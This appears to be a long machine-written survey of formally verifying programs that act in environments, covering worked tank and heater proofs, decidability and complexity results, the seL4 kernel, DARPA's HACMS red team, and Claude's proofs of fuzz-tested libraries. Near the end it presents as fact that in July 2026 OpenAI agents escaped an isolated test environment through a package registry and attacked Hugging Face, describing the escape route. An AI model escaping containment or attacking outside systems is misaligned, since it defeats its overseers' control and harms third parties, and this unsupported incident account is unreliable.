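# The tractability of formally verifying programs that act in complex environments

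## What a proof about a program in an environment says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of one, has a stated property in every case the model allows. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to look for bugs and to prove a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, correct. Many programs matter because of what they do to something else, as when a thermostat heats a room or an autopilot moves a rudder. A program's environment is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects. A proof about what the program achieves in its environment also needs a mathematical description of that environment, called the environment model. Much of the difficulty comes from what this model has to contain.

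*Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) describes a verification problem as having three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the system must have. The property, when written in mathematics, is usually called the specification. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails.

Unlike a proof, testing covers only some cases. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) granted that testing is very good at revealing bugs but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". That is slightly too strong, because if a program has only a few possible inputs, running it on all of them amounts to a proof. But when a program keeps interacting with an environment, each input is a whole history of interaction, and the number of possible histories very quickly becomes too large to test them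 all.

### A valve and a tank

Take a tank that holds 100 litres. A pump draws water from it and suffers damage if the level falls below 20. Once a minute a program reads the level and sends an order to the inlet valve:

    if level < 50
    then order the valve open
    else order the valve closed

The valve's motor is slow, so an order takes effect only in the following minute. An open valve lets in 10 litres a minute and a closed one lets in nothing. The pump draws anything from 0 to 6 litres a minute, in no particular pattern. With x for the level, v for the valve (1 if open, 0 if closed) and d for the pump's draw, the environment model is one line:

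x(next) = x + 10v − d, where 0 ≤ d ≤ 6.

The specification is that x stays between 20 and 100 at every reading. The tank starts with 50 litres and the valve closed. Even if the pump draws only whole litres, an hour of operation has 7^60 possible histories, about 5 × 10^50.

A proof can cover them all with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The specification itself is not an invariant, because an open valve at 95 litres satisfies it, and a minute later the tank may hold 105. The program never has the valve open at 95 litres, but the proof has to establish this, so the invariant must be a stronger condition that excludes that state. One such condition is that either the valve is open and 38 ≤ x < 60, or the valve is closed and 44 ≤ x < 70. The starting state satisfies it, and four cases cover every possible step.

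| Valve now | Level now | Level a minute later | Valve then |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 38 to under 50 | 42 to under 60 | open |
| open | 50 to under 60 | 54 to under 70 | closed |
| closed | 44 to under 50 | 38 to under 50 | open |
| closed | 50 to under 70 | 44 to under 70 | closed |

Every row that starts inside the condition ends inside it, so the condition holds after every minute the system runs. Both ranges lie between 20 and 100, which completes the proof.

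Suppose the tank has a crack that loses 5 litres a minute, which the model omits. The table's arithmetic is still correct for the equation above, but in the real tank the pump and crack together can remove 11 litres a minute, while the open valve supplies 10. If the pump draws its maximum from the start, the level is 39 litres after one minute and 28 after two, because the order to open the valve has not yet taken effect. Once the valve opens, the level still falls by a litre a minute, reaching 19 litres at the eleventh minute and zero after half an hour.

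### The form of the theorem

So the table proves a conditional statement. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) gives the general form: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Computer scientists often call this the assume-guarantee form and write A for the assumption and G for the guarantee. For the tank, A is the one-line equation, the bounds on d, and the starting state, and G is 20 ≤ x ≤ 100.

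The survey also contrasts ordinary software, which engineers judge against "a fixed and known machine model", with AI systems, especially robots, which work in environments "that are at best partially known by the system designer". This contrast is perhaps a little too sharp, because a processor is also a physical object, and its manual is an assumption about it, though an unusually well-tested one. But the contrast seems broadly right, since a model of a street can be wrong in many more ways than a model of an instruction set.

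The survey mentions the option of proving only that the system acts correctly given what it knows, without modelling the real environment. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) adds that this puts a much heavier burden on the specification. For example, we can prove that the tank program orders the valve open whenever the sensor reads below 50 without modelling how water behaves, but this remains true even while the cracked tank drains.

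*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) describes two ways a verified system can still fail. The assumption may be false in the real world, as with the crack, or the system may meet its formal requirement and still behave badly. The paper's example of the second is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can score well by repeatedly dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

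An environment model is adequate if it covers what really happens. Adequacy has worried requirements engineers, who work out what software should achieve before it is written, for decades. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, which reviews the software engineer Michael Jackson's work on the problem, gives the example of an automatic handbrake that must release when the driver wants to start. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it monitors the engine speed. This is correct if the engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and someone presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to start. The reasoning is valid, but the first assumption is false. On a hot day, the air conditioning can come on and speed up the engine, which releases the handbrake even though nobody has pressed the accelerator.

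Van Lamsweerde also cites the Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Two people died (Ladkin, 1995, *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*). Van Lamsweerde suggests that the braking logic may have rested on an unstated assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. But an aquaplaning plane can move along the runway without its wheels turning. Checking the deduction would not have revealed this mistake, because it was in a premise.

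### Ways of getting the proof

The tank proof is small enough to find by hand. For bigger systems there are several standard methods, and real projects tend to mix them.

Model checking automatically searches the states that a program and its environment can reach together. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis stress in their *Turing Lecture* that when the property fails, the method also produces a run that shows the failure. Model checking needs a finite number of states or a finite simplification of the system. If the level is measured in whole litres, the tank has 202 combinations of level and valve position, and a model checker would find that 48 of them are reachable. Given the cracked tank, it could return the eleven-minute run above.

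In interactive theorem proving, a person writes the proof in a formal language and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. This works even for infinitely many states, because the proof can use induction, as in the table. The Future of Life Institute notes that theorem provers scale to larger systems than model checkers, but the proofs are so unwieldy that people struggle to explore or summarize them.

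Abstract interpretation runs the program on sets of values, such as all levels from 38 to under 50, instead of a single level. The result depends heavily on the choice of sets. An analysis that tracks one range for the level but not the valve position must allow for both positions every minute, so the range keeps growing until it includes an overflow that can't happen.

A refinement proof shows that a detailed version of a system, such as the compiled code with its sensor readings and rounding, does only what a simpler version allows. If the simpler version never does something, the detailed version never does it either, so the hard reasoning can be done on the simpler version, which may be only a few lines long.

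### Allowing more than can happen

An inaccurate model can still be useful if it is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every real behaviour and some impossible ones. If the program is safe under every behaviour the model allows, it is safe under the real ones.

The easiest way for formal verification to protect against ignorance of the environment is to assume a wider range of conditions. Suppose the tank's designer doubts the figure of 6 litres and lets d be anything from 0 to 10. The proof still holds if the lower ends of the two ranges are moved down to 30 (open) and 40 (closed). The new theorem covers the loss of up to 4 extra litres a minute through a crack, a second tap or someone with a bucket, even if the designer thought of none of these.

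A model that allows more behaviour than the real environment can cause verification to reject a safe program. Suppose the pump draws at most 6 litres a minute, except in bursts of 12 that occupy at most one minute in any ten. The simple model "d is between 0 and 12" also allows a history in which the burst never ends. In that history the level drops by 2 litres a minute even with the valve open, so the verification fails, although the level in the real tank never goes below 32. The designer can fix this by having the model count the minutes since the last burst, but that multiplies the number of states to examine and makes the proof depend on another claim about the pump.

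How much of a problem over-approximation causes depends on the environment. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) say it is usually acceptable for device drivers and similar software, because the interface between program and environment is well defined. For a self-driving car in city traffic, they expect it to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. If the model lets the other cars do anything a car can physically do, some of its histories end in a crash whatever the program does.

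### Four costs

"How hard is it to verify this program?" runs together four kinds of work, and they don't rise and fall together.

Someone has to write the environment model. The tank's model took one line, but Seshia reported in 2012 that modeling a relatively simple microcontroller, to prove bounds on a program's running time, took several months of mostly manual work. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) says that a faithful and sufficiently precise model may be "difficult or even impossible" to provide, and gives self-driving cars among human drivers as an example. It is worth having a computer check that the model doesn't contradict itself. If a typo made the pump's smallest draw 6 and its largest 0, no history would satisfy the assumptions, so every specification would hold, even an absurd one.

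Writing the specification is a separate job. Seshia observes that specifications are rarely complete, and that deciding when verification is finished often depends on whether one has written enough properties and the right ones. The tank's specification includes nothing about wear, so a program that switched the valve every minute could satisfy it. A computer can look for contradictions in the specification too, but it cannot verify that the specification captures what people want because, as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark point out, nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

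In 2012, finding a proof often required human insight into at least the form of the invariants, such as the one that excluded an open valve at 95 litres. Automated proof search has improved a great deal since then, though for some kinds of environment no algorithm can settle every case. Once a formal proof exists, a proof checker can check every step, whether a person or a machine found the proof.

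We still have to establish that the model is adequate, and no computer can deduce that from the model itself, because the model is in doubt. (Some philosophers and computer scientists dispute that proofs can establish anything about the physical world at all.) The evidence comes from measurement, testing and people who know the equipment. Seshia and colleagues propose building systems around assumptions that the system itself can monitor while it runs. A monitor on the tank could raise an alarm if the level drops by more than 6 litres in a minute with the valve closed, which would show that the model is wrong. In the run above, the crack and the pump take 11 litres in the first minute, so the alarm goes off ten minutes before the level passes the limit. If the pump is idle that minute, the drop is 5 litres, which the model allows, so there is no alarm.

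## One heater controller under six models of its surroundings

The effect of the environment model on the difficulty of verification is easiest to see if the program stays the same while the model changes. Take a program that controls the heater in a room. Once a minute it reads the temperature and applies these rules:

    if temperature ≤ 19 then switch the heater on
    if temperature ≥ 21 then switch the heater off
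    otherwise leave the heater as it is

The specification is that the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees. It starts at 20 degrees with the heater off.

Most known results are about whole classes of systems rather than one heater. Computer scientists call a class of yes-or-no questions decidable if a single algorithm answers every question in it correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm can. An undecidable class may still contain many easy questions, often including the ones about the heater.

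### Finitely many states

The coarsest model measures the temperature in whole degrees from 10 to 30. Each minute, the temperature rises by 0 or 1 if the heater is on and falls by 0 or 1 if it is off. The model has 42 states, one for each combination of temperature and heater setting. A model checker that starts at 20 degrees and follows every possible step finds that only six states can occur: 19, 20 and 21 degrees, each with the heater on or off. All six satisfy the specification, which completes the proof.

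The search looks at each state and each step at most once, so the time it takes is linear in the size of the model. But each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the number of states. Recording whether each of ten windows is open multiplies the number by 2^10, or 1,024, and forty such facts multiply it by about 10^12. This is called the state explosion problem. Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that computers have it too, since a machine with m bits of memory is finite but has 2^m states. For one kilobyte of memory, the number of states has 2,467 digits.

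So a short description can describe an enormous model. Checking a finite-state system is PSPACE-complete in the length of its description. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

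A common remedy is to leave details out of the model. If no combination of open windows can change the temperature by more than the 42-state model already allows, that model also covers the house with ten windows, so there is no need to search the larger model's 43,008 states.

### Clocks

Boilers don't run in whole-minute steps, so a better model treats time as continuous. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at the same speed. It can reset its clocks and compare their values with whole numbers.

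A clock can't track a temperature, which goes up and down, so the designer has to restate the heater problem in terms of durations. Suppose the room takes at least 5 minutes to cool from 19 degrees to 18, the program takes up to a minute to notice that the room has reached 19, and the boiler then takes up to 2 minutes to fire. The room never gets too cold if the boiler always fires before a clock started when the room reaches 19 degrees reads 5 minutes, and here the boiler fires by minute 3.

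A clock has infinitely many possible readings, but an algorithm can sort them into finitely many groups. An automaton with only one clock can't distinguish 3.2 from 3.7, because both lie between the same whole numbers. With two clocks, it also matters which has the larger fractional part, because that clock reaches its next whole number first. Surveys of hybrid automata call this grouping region equivalence, and *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) describes it as the reason model checking works for timed automata. If the largest number the automaton compares a clock with is 5, one clock has 12 regions and two clocks have 194.

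The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Even so, Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved that deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete. The same problem is also PSPACE-complete for a finite-state system with a short description, so continuous time by itself does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

### Rates known only as intervals

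The next model includes the temperature itself as a real number. The designer doesn't know exactly how fast the room warms or cools, only that it gains between 0.1 and 0.3 degrees a minute with the heater on and loses between 0.05 and 0.2 with it off. The rate can vary in any way within these limits. For simplicity, the heater in this model responds immediately.

The heater is still easy to verify by hand. It stays on for another minute only if the last reading was below 21, so the room can't get above 21.3. It stays off only if the last reading was above 19, so the room can't fall below 18.8.

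The general problem is much harder. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies automata whose variables change at rates within fixed intervals. Its example is a water tank whose level rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a second or falls by 2 to 4, depending on a valve. The paper gives a PSPACE algorithm that works under two conditions. The automaton must never compare two variables that change at different rates, and it must give a variable a new value from a fixed range whenever that variable's interval of rates changes. The algorithm translates a system with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks.

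If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause, to a timed automaton is enough. The proof shows that the automaton can simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can carry out any computation. This is possible because the exact value of a real number, such as a room's temperature, can store a counter of any size, for example by representing n as 2^−n.

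The heater breaks the second condition because the temperature switches from falling to rising when the heater comes on, without jumping to a new value. Adding a time limit doesn't make the general problem decidable either. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that the time-limited problem is decidable if no variable ever decreases, but undecidable if rates can be both positive and negative, as they are for a room's temperature.

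The designer can avoid this problem by making the model less precise. When the program switches the heater off, the temperature is somewhere between 21 and 21.3. The new model replaces the exact temperature at that moment with any value in that range, and does the same between 18.8 and 19 when the heater comes on. It allows everything the old model did and satisfies both conditions, so the PSPACE algorithm applies.

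### Differential equations

A physicist would describe the room with an equation. If it is 5 degrees outside, the temperature T might obey

dT/dt = 0.4u − 0.01(T − 5),

where t is the time in minutes and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The heater adds 0.4 degrees a minute, and the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside. The program and the equation together form a hybrid system, one that combines discrete program steps with continuous physical change.

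Reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable, and Platzer (2012) explains in *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* that no mechanical set of proof rules can prove all the truths about these systems and no falsehoods. This limit on proof follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because program loops and differential equations can each express the arithmetic of whole numbers on their own.

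Platzer proved that hybrid systems, which combine discrete programs with differential equations, are no harder to reason about than either part alone. Given all the truths about differential equations, or all the truths about discrete programs, the rules of Platzer's logic derive every truth that the logic can express about hybrid systems. Logicians call this relative completeness. In the heater's case, the proof splits into an invariant about the readings and some questions that involve no program, such as whether the room can warm from just under 21 degrees to over 21.3 in one minute with u = 1.

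Facts about discrete programs are enough even for smooth motion, because the equation can be replaced by many small steps of length h, each of which adds h times the current rate to T. These steps introduce errors. In Platzer's example, a point moving around a circle never leaves the disc, but every approximation by straight steps does, however small the steps are. The proof rule therefore requires that, up to any given time, small enough steps keep the system inside the permitted region with some margin. The heater has a margin of at least 0.7 degrees. Claims with no margin, like the one about the circle, need a further argument.

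Researchers often blame undecidability on unphysical precision, since no thermometer can distinguish 21 degrees from 21 and a trillionth. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) shows that this is partly right. It considers claims that stay true if the numbers change very slightly, which in practice means asking for "above 20" rather than "at least 20". Every true claim of this kind that a system can reach some state is provable, even with no limit on the number of steps. So if a hybrid system can fail, and can still fail after a tiny change to its numbers, there is a proof that it can fail.

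The theorem doesn't cover claims that a system never fails, however often its loop repeats. Such loops can count through the whole numbers, so these claims can encode arithmetic questions that no set of proof rules fully covers. The heater's specification is a claim of this kind, and it has an easy proof, though the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

### Probabilities

Suppose the sensor has a one-in-a-million chance each minute of sticking at 20 degrees for good. After that, the program would never change the heater's setting, and the room would eventually get too hot or too cold. No proof can show that the room always stays between 18 and 22 degrees, so the useful question is how likely a failure is within some period. The chance that the sensor sticks within a year is about 41%.

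The standard model for such questions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, some choices in each state, and a probability for every possible next state after each choice. If there are finitely many states and whoever makes the choices can see the current one, an algorithm can find the highest possible probability of failure by solving a system of linear inequalities with one unknown per state. This takes time polynomial in the number of states, which may still be huge because of state explosion.

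If the sensor can be wrong by a degree either way, the best decision can depend on the entire history of readings, since older readings carry information about the true temperature. The controller in effect has to track a probability for every possible temperature, and there are infinitely many possible sets of these probabilities. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that with no time limit, it is undecidable whether some controller can reach its goal with more than a given probability.

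But this theorem is about finding a controller, and the heater already has one. Its program uses only the latest reading and the current setting. If the room has finitely many states, the room, the noisy sensor and the program together form another finite probabilistic system, and the polynomial algorithm works. So sensor noise can make it impossible to decide whether a good controller exists, even when any particular simple controller is easy to check.

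### An opponent

Suppose someone in the house tries to defeat the heater by opening and closing windows at the worst moments. This does not make it harder to verify an existing program against a finite-state model, because the model checker already follows every step the model allows, including those a malicious person would choose.

Reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm writes the controller from its specification, is harder with an opponent because the algorithm has to find a response to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves. Specifications for synthesis often use linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from such specifications is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2^n, where n is the length of the specification. For n =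 10, that is about 10^308.

Designers can avoid much of this by writing simpler specifications. A specification in a fragment called GR(1) can require that certain things keep happening, provided that certain things in the environment also keep happening. For example, if someone keeps shutting the windows, the room must keep getting back to 20 degrees. The specification can also include rules about single steps. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that synthesis for GR(1) needs only about N^3 symbolic steps, where N is the number of states and each symbolic step handles a whole set of states at once. N is still exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables, but this grows far more slowly than a double exponential.

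People who share a house usually want things like fresh air and low bills, and aren't trying to make the heater controller fail. Bruyère and colleagues study environments that have several goals and act rationally. A rational environment never chooses a behaviour when another one, against the same program, would achieve all the same goals and at least one more. For a fixed program and goals in linear temporal logic, verification is PSPACE-complete, which is no worse than ordinary model checking. If the design leaves some of the program's choices open and every resulting version must be correct, verification is 2EXPTIME-complete.

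### More realism, less difficulty

Verifying the controller against rational residents can be harder than verifying it against malicious ones. For parity objectives, a simple way of expressing goals about what happens infinitely often, checking a fixed program against an unrestricted environment takes polynomial time. Bruyère and colleagues prove that checking it against a rational environment is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no polynomial algorithm. With this more realistic model, the algorithm has to work out which behaviours are rational before it can ignore the others.

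The heater's differential equation is another example. It describes the room better than the intervals do and belongs to a more difficult class, but the interval proof still covers it. As long as the room is between 18 and 22 degrees, the equation gives a loss of 0.13 to 0.17 degrees a minute with the heater off and a gain of 0.23 to 0.27 with it on, and these rates lie within the intervals. The room can't leave that range, because it would first have to pass 18.8 or 21.3 degrees, which the proof rules out. The intervals also hold for any outdoor temperature from 2 to 8 degrees, even if it changes during the night, so the interval model gives a stronger theorem despite being less precise.

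As with the pump's bursts, the vaguer model can also reject a program that works. By the equation, the heater warms the room from 19 degrees to 21 in 8 minutes, but the interval model allows this to take 20. If the heater had to do it within 12 minutes, verification would therefore fail in the interval model. Even so, Henzinger and colleagues recommend interval models as conservative approximations of more complicated motion. Another option is to cover the continuous range of states with finitely many cells, as the designers of some aircraft systems do.

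### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The program is the same in all six models. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns arbitrary programs. If some programs have a property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

The heater program can be changed so that each minute it also carries out one step of an unrelated computation, and switches the heater on permanently if that computation ever finishes. The new program is safe if and only if the computation never finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether any given heater program is safe could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can do this.

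In Pérez-Acle's example, the unrelated computation looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. If the heater program did this, proving it safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. If it were unsafe, one could prove that simply by running it until the search succeeded. More generally, Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can eventually confirm every violation of a rule like "never do this", but any checker that makes no mistakes leaves some safe programs unconfirmed, including one about as long as the checker. For a rule like "always answer eventually", a checker can't confirm every violation either.

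A time limit makes all these questions decidable, because a checker can run the program for the permitted time. But a checker that is never wrong must spend nearly that long on some programs, unless it sometimes gives no answer.

The programs that cause trouble seem to be unusual. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among programs whose status the simulation could settle, running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. This is only weak evidence about real software, which isn't random and may be written by someone trying to fool the checker.

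*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) attributes the asymmetry to the logical form of the claims. A Σ1 claim is that some number passes a finite check, and a Π1 claim is that every number does. "This program has a flaw" is Σ1, because a single input that triggers the flaw proves it. "This program is safe" is Π1, so passed tests prove it only if they cover every possible case.

They also prove that a cleverer search doesn't remove the limit. An AI will report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, whatever computable method it uses to choose inputs and decide when to give up. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends a related limit to AI systems that judge whether programs do something harmful.

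Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the broadest conclusion, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that nobody can build a verifier for general AI that is always right, always gives an answer and is fast. To address the objection that real computers are finite, Gumbau Mezquita cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can check a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations at once.

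Someone installing a heater needs a proof only for one configuration, or for a family simple enough to reason about. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle any single finite system. The remaining obstacle is that the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, which rules out a fast general method if P ≠ PSPACE, as most complexity theorists believe.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for some kinds of self-rewriting, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program's next version will keep a safety property. From this, Gumbau Mezquita infers that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, but that doesn't follow. The heater program could set new thresholds every night, forever, always taking the lower one from between 18.5 and 19.5 and the upper one from between 20.5 and 21.5. With the interval rates, the room would stay between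 18.3 and 21.8 for any such thresholds, so a single proof would cover all the future versions. The theorem is an obstacle if a system may rewrite itself in any way at all.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so random data has high complexity. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system can't prove that any particular record both complies with a policy and has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first such record. The record would then have low complexity, which contradicts the proof.

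Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record of high complexity. But the argument is only about proving that a record has high complexity, and it would work without the policy. A log of a million random temperatures between 18 and 22 has very high complexity, yet a computer can verify that it complies by checking each entry. In general, if a claim is true and a finite computation can check it, an ordinary proof system can prove it. Kang and Kim use this fact in their own argument. So the theorem rules out proving that a record is both compliant and incompressible, and there is rarely a reason to want such a proof.

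None of these results shows that a particular useful program is unprovable, a conclusion that Kang and Kim call a misreading of undecidability. They recommend building a system so that its safety is proved before deployment. The original heater program is an example, because it is short and does nothing hard to predict. Adding the Goldbach search would make it unverifiable for no benefit. Linux takes the recommended approach with eBPF, its system for adding small programs to the kernel. The checker admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones, but the programmer can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it passes.

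Programmers can also help by adding annotations that supply parts of the proof. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) explains that a tool may be unable to verify a correct program without them. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes leaving the search for proofs to powerful AI, because finding a proof is much harder than checking one and the checker may need only a few hundred lines of code.

A proof still depends on the checker, the consistency of the mathematical theory, the definitions in the specification and the adequacy of the environment model. Kang and Kim illustrate the dependence on the environment model with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents escaped through a package registry, a server that supplied software to the environment. The test setup relied on the assumption that the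 registry could only be used to fetch packages, but the agents could also use it to send requests elsewhere. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

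## Software on a known machine: the seL4 kernel and Claude's proofs of compiled libraries

A processor is probably the best understood environment a program can have, so proofs about programs that only have to compute correctly on one should be among the easiest proofs of this kind. The first large proof still took about 20 person-years.

### 8,700 lines of C

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It divides up memory, switches between programs and passes messages between them. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described their formal verification of seL4 in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

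Klein's team used refinement with three layers. The top layer specifies what each operation does but leaves a lot open. For instance, it lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run. The middle layer adds the data structures and algorithms, including the scheduler's rule for choosing, and the bottom layer is the C code. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what the middle layer allows, and that the middle layer does only what the top layer allows.

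According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine.

For the 2009 theorem, the team assumed that the C compiler translated the code correctly, that about 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and that the 1,200 lines of boot code left the machine in the right starting state. They also assumed that the hardware behaved as its manual describes, including the caches and the address-translation unit, which the kernel has to manage itself. The team later proved that the compiled binary does what the C code specifies, which removed the assumption about the compiler, but the assumption about the hardware remains.

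In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues studied what makes such proofs long, using about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement, counting all the definitions it relies on. A statement twice as big tends to need a proof four times as long. Breaking a claim into parts can therefore shorten the proof. If a claim of size 10 splits cleanly into ten claims of size 1, then by this relationship their combined proofs would be a tenth as long.

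That may be part of why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy wrote and proved correct in three person-years. Fisher and colleagues note that CompCert runs as a series of more than ten independent passes, so its proof divides the same way, while the parts of a microkernel depend on each other. Correctness is also much easier to define for a compiler, whose output must behave as the source code does, than for a kernel, for which nobody has so short a definition.

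### Attackers inside the aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought in professional attackers to test verified software in its HACMS programme. At the start, this Red Team had six weeks with the source code and documents of several vehicles, including an ordinary quadcopter. They learned to take over the quadcopter in mid-flight and crash its operator's computer. Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common memory errors, and proved that the aircraft drops any message without valid credentials. The Red Team got another six weeks and could not break in.

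In the next phase, the engineers added seL4 to split the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the verified critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. This time DARPA gave the Red Team administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera program during a flight, but they couldn't get out of the partition, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. They also failed against Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, which used a similar arrangement.

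The Red Team attacked a real chip and failed, which is some evidence that the machine model was adequate. It isn't strong evidence, because HACMS assumed the hardware was correct and ruled out physical access.

The theorems about the aircraft also don't guarantee that messages will reach it. One of them guarantees that the motor controller will eventually act on every valid message the quadcopter receives, but an enemy can jam the signal so that it receives none.

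### A machine model without a clock

Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It is easy to prove that the program accepts the right password and rejects all others. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so someone who can measure the difference can find the letters one after another, in at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion.

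This is a timing side channel. The proof contains no mistake, but its model of the machine relates inputs to answers and leaves out time, so slow and fast rejections are identical in the model.

Some side channels come from the processor and aren't visible in the code. Two partitions on a chip usually share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When one partition uses a lot of memory, it pushes the other's data out of the cache, which the other can detect because its next reads are slower. seL4's developers proved that the kernel can stop information from passing between partitions, but the theorem covers only what their model includes, such as memory contents and messages.

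In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which exploit the fact that a processor starts executing instructions before it has determined whether they should run. The processor discards the results of those that shouldn't have run, but they leave traces in the cache. A model in which every instruction runs completely or not at all doesn't include these traces.

Widening the model is harder here than it was for the tank's pump, because an instruction-set manual doesn't give the time each instruction takes, and chip makers keep many of the relevant details secret. seL4's developers have proposed that the kernel clear or divide up the shared parts of the chip whenever it switches partitions. A proof would then require knowing which parts can affect timing, but not by how much.

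### Fuzz tests as theorems

One lesson Fisher and colleagues drew from seL4 and similar projects was not to verify existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. They also cited a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs about 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

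The specifications came from fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a library on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and records any crash. Its entry point is the small piece of code that passes each input to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

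Claude proved this for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines.

The environment model describes a RISC-V processor, which has a fairly simple instruction set, and how Linux treats a running program. The program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and its file contains all the library code it needs. According to OpenNET, this leaves out problems with multiple threads, libraries that a program loads as it runs, and faulty hardware.

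Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people use the libraries in a different form, running them on x86 or ARM processors and loading a different version of the standard C library at run time. Strictly speaking, the theorems don't apply to those binaries, but they are still decent evidence about them because many memory errors are in the C source and would affect every version.

"Doesn't crash" is also a weak specification. A library for reading data files could satisfy it while turning every 4 into a 5. In a few cases the project proved stronger properties. For example, according to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

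Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team tested the description's adequacy, or whether it matches the Python people actually use, by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs that differed were known edge cases.

### When a proof failed

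A proof attempt can fail because nobody has found the right argument or because the claim is false. If the claim is false, the attempt tends to get stuck at a particular instruction, such as a memory write that nothing keeps within bounds, and that instruction is a good place to look for a bug.

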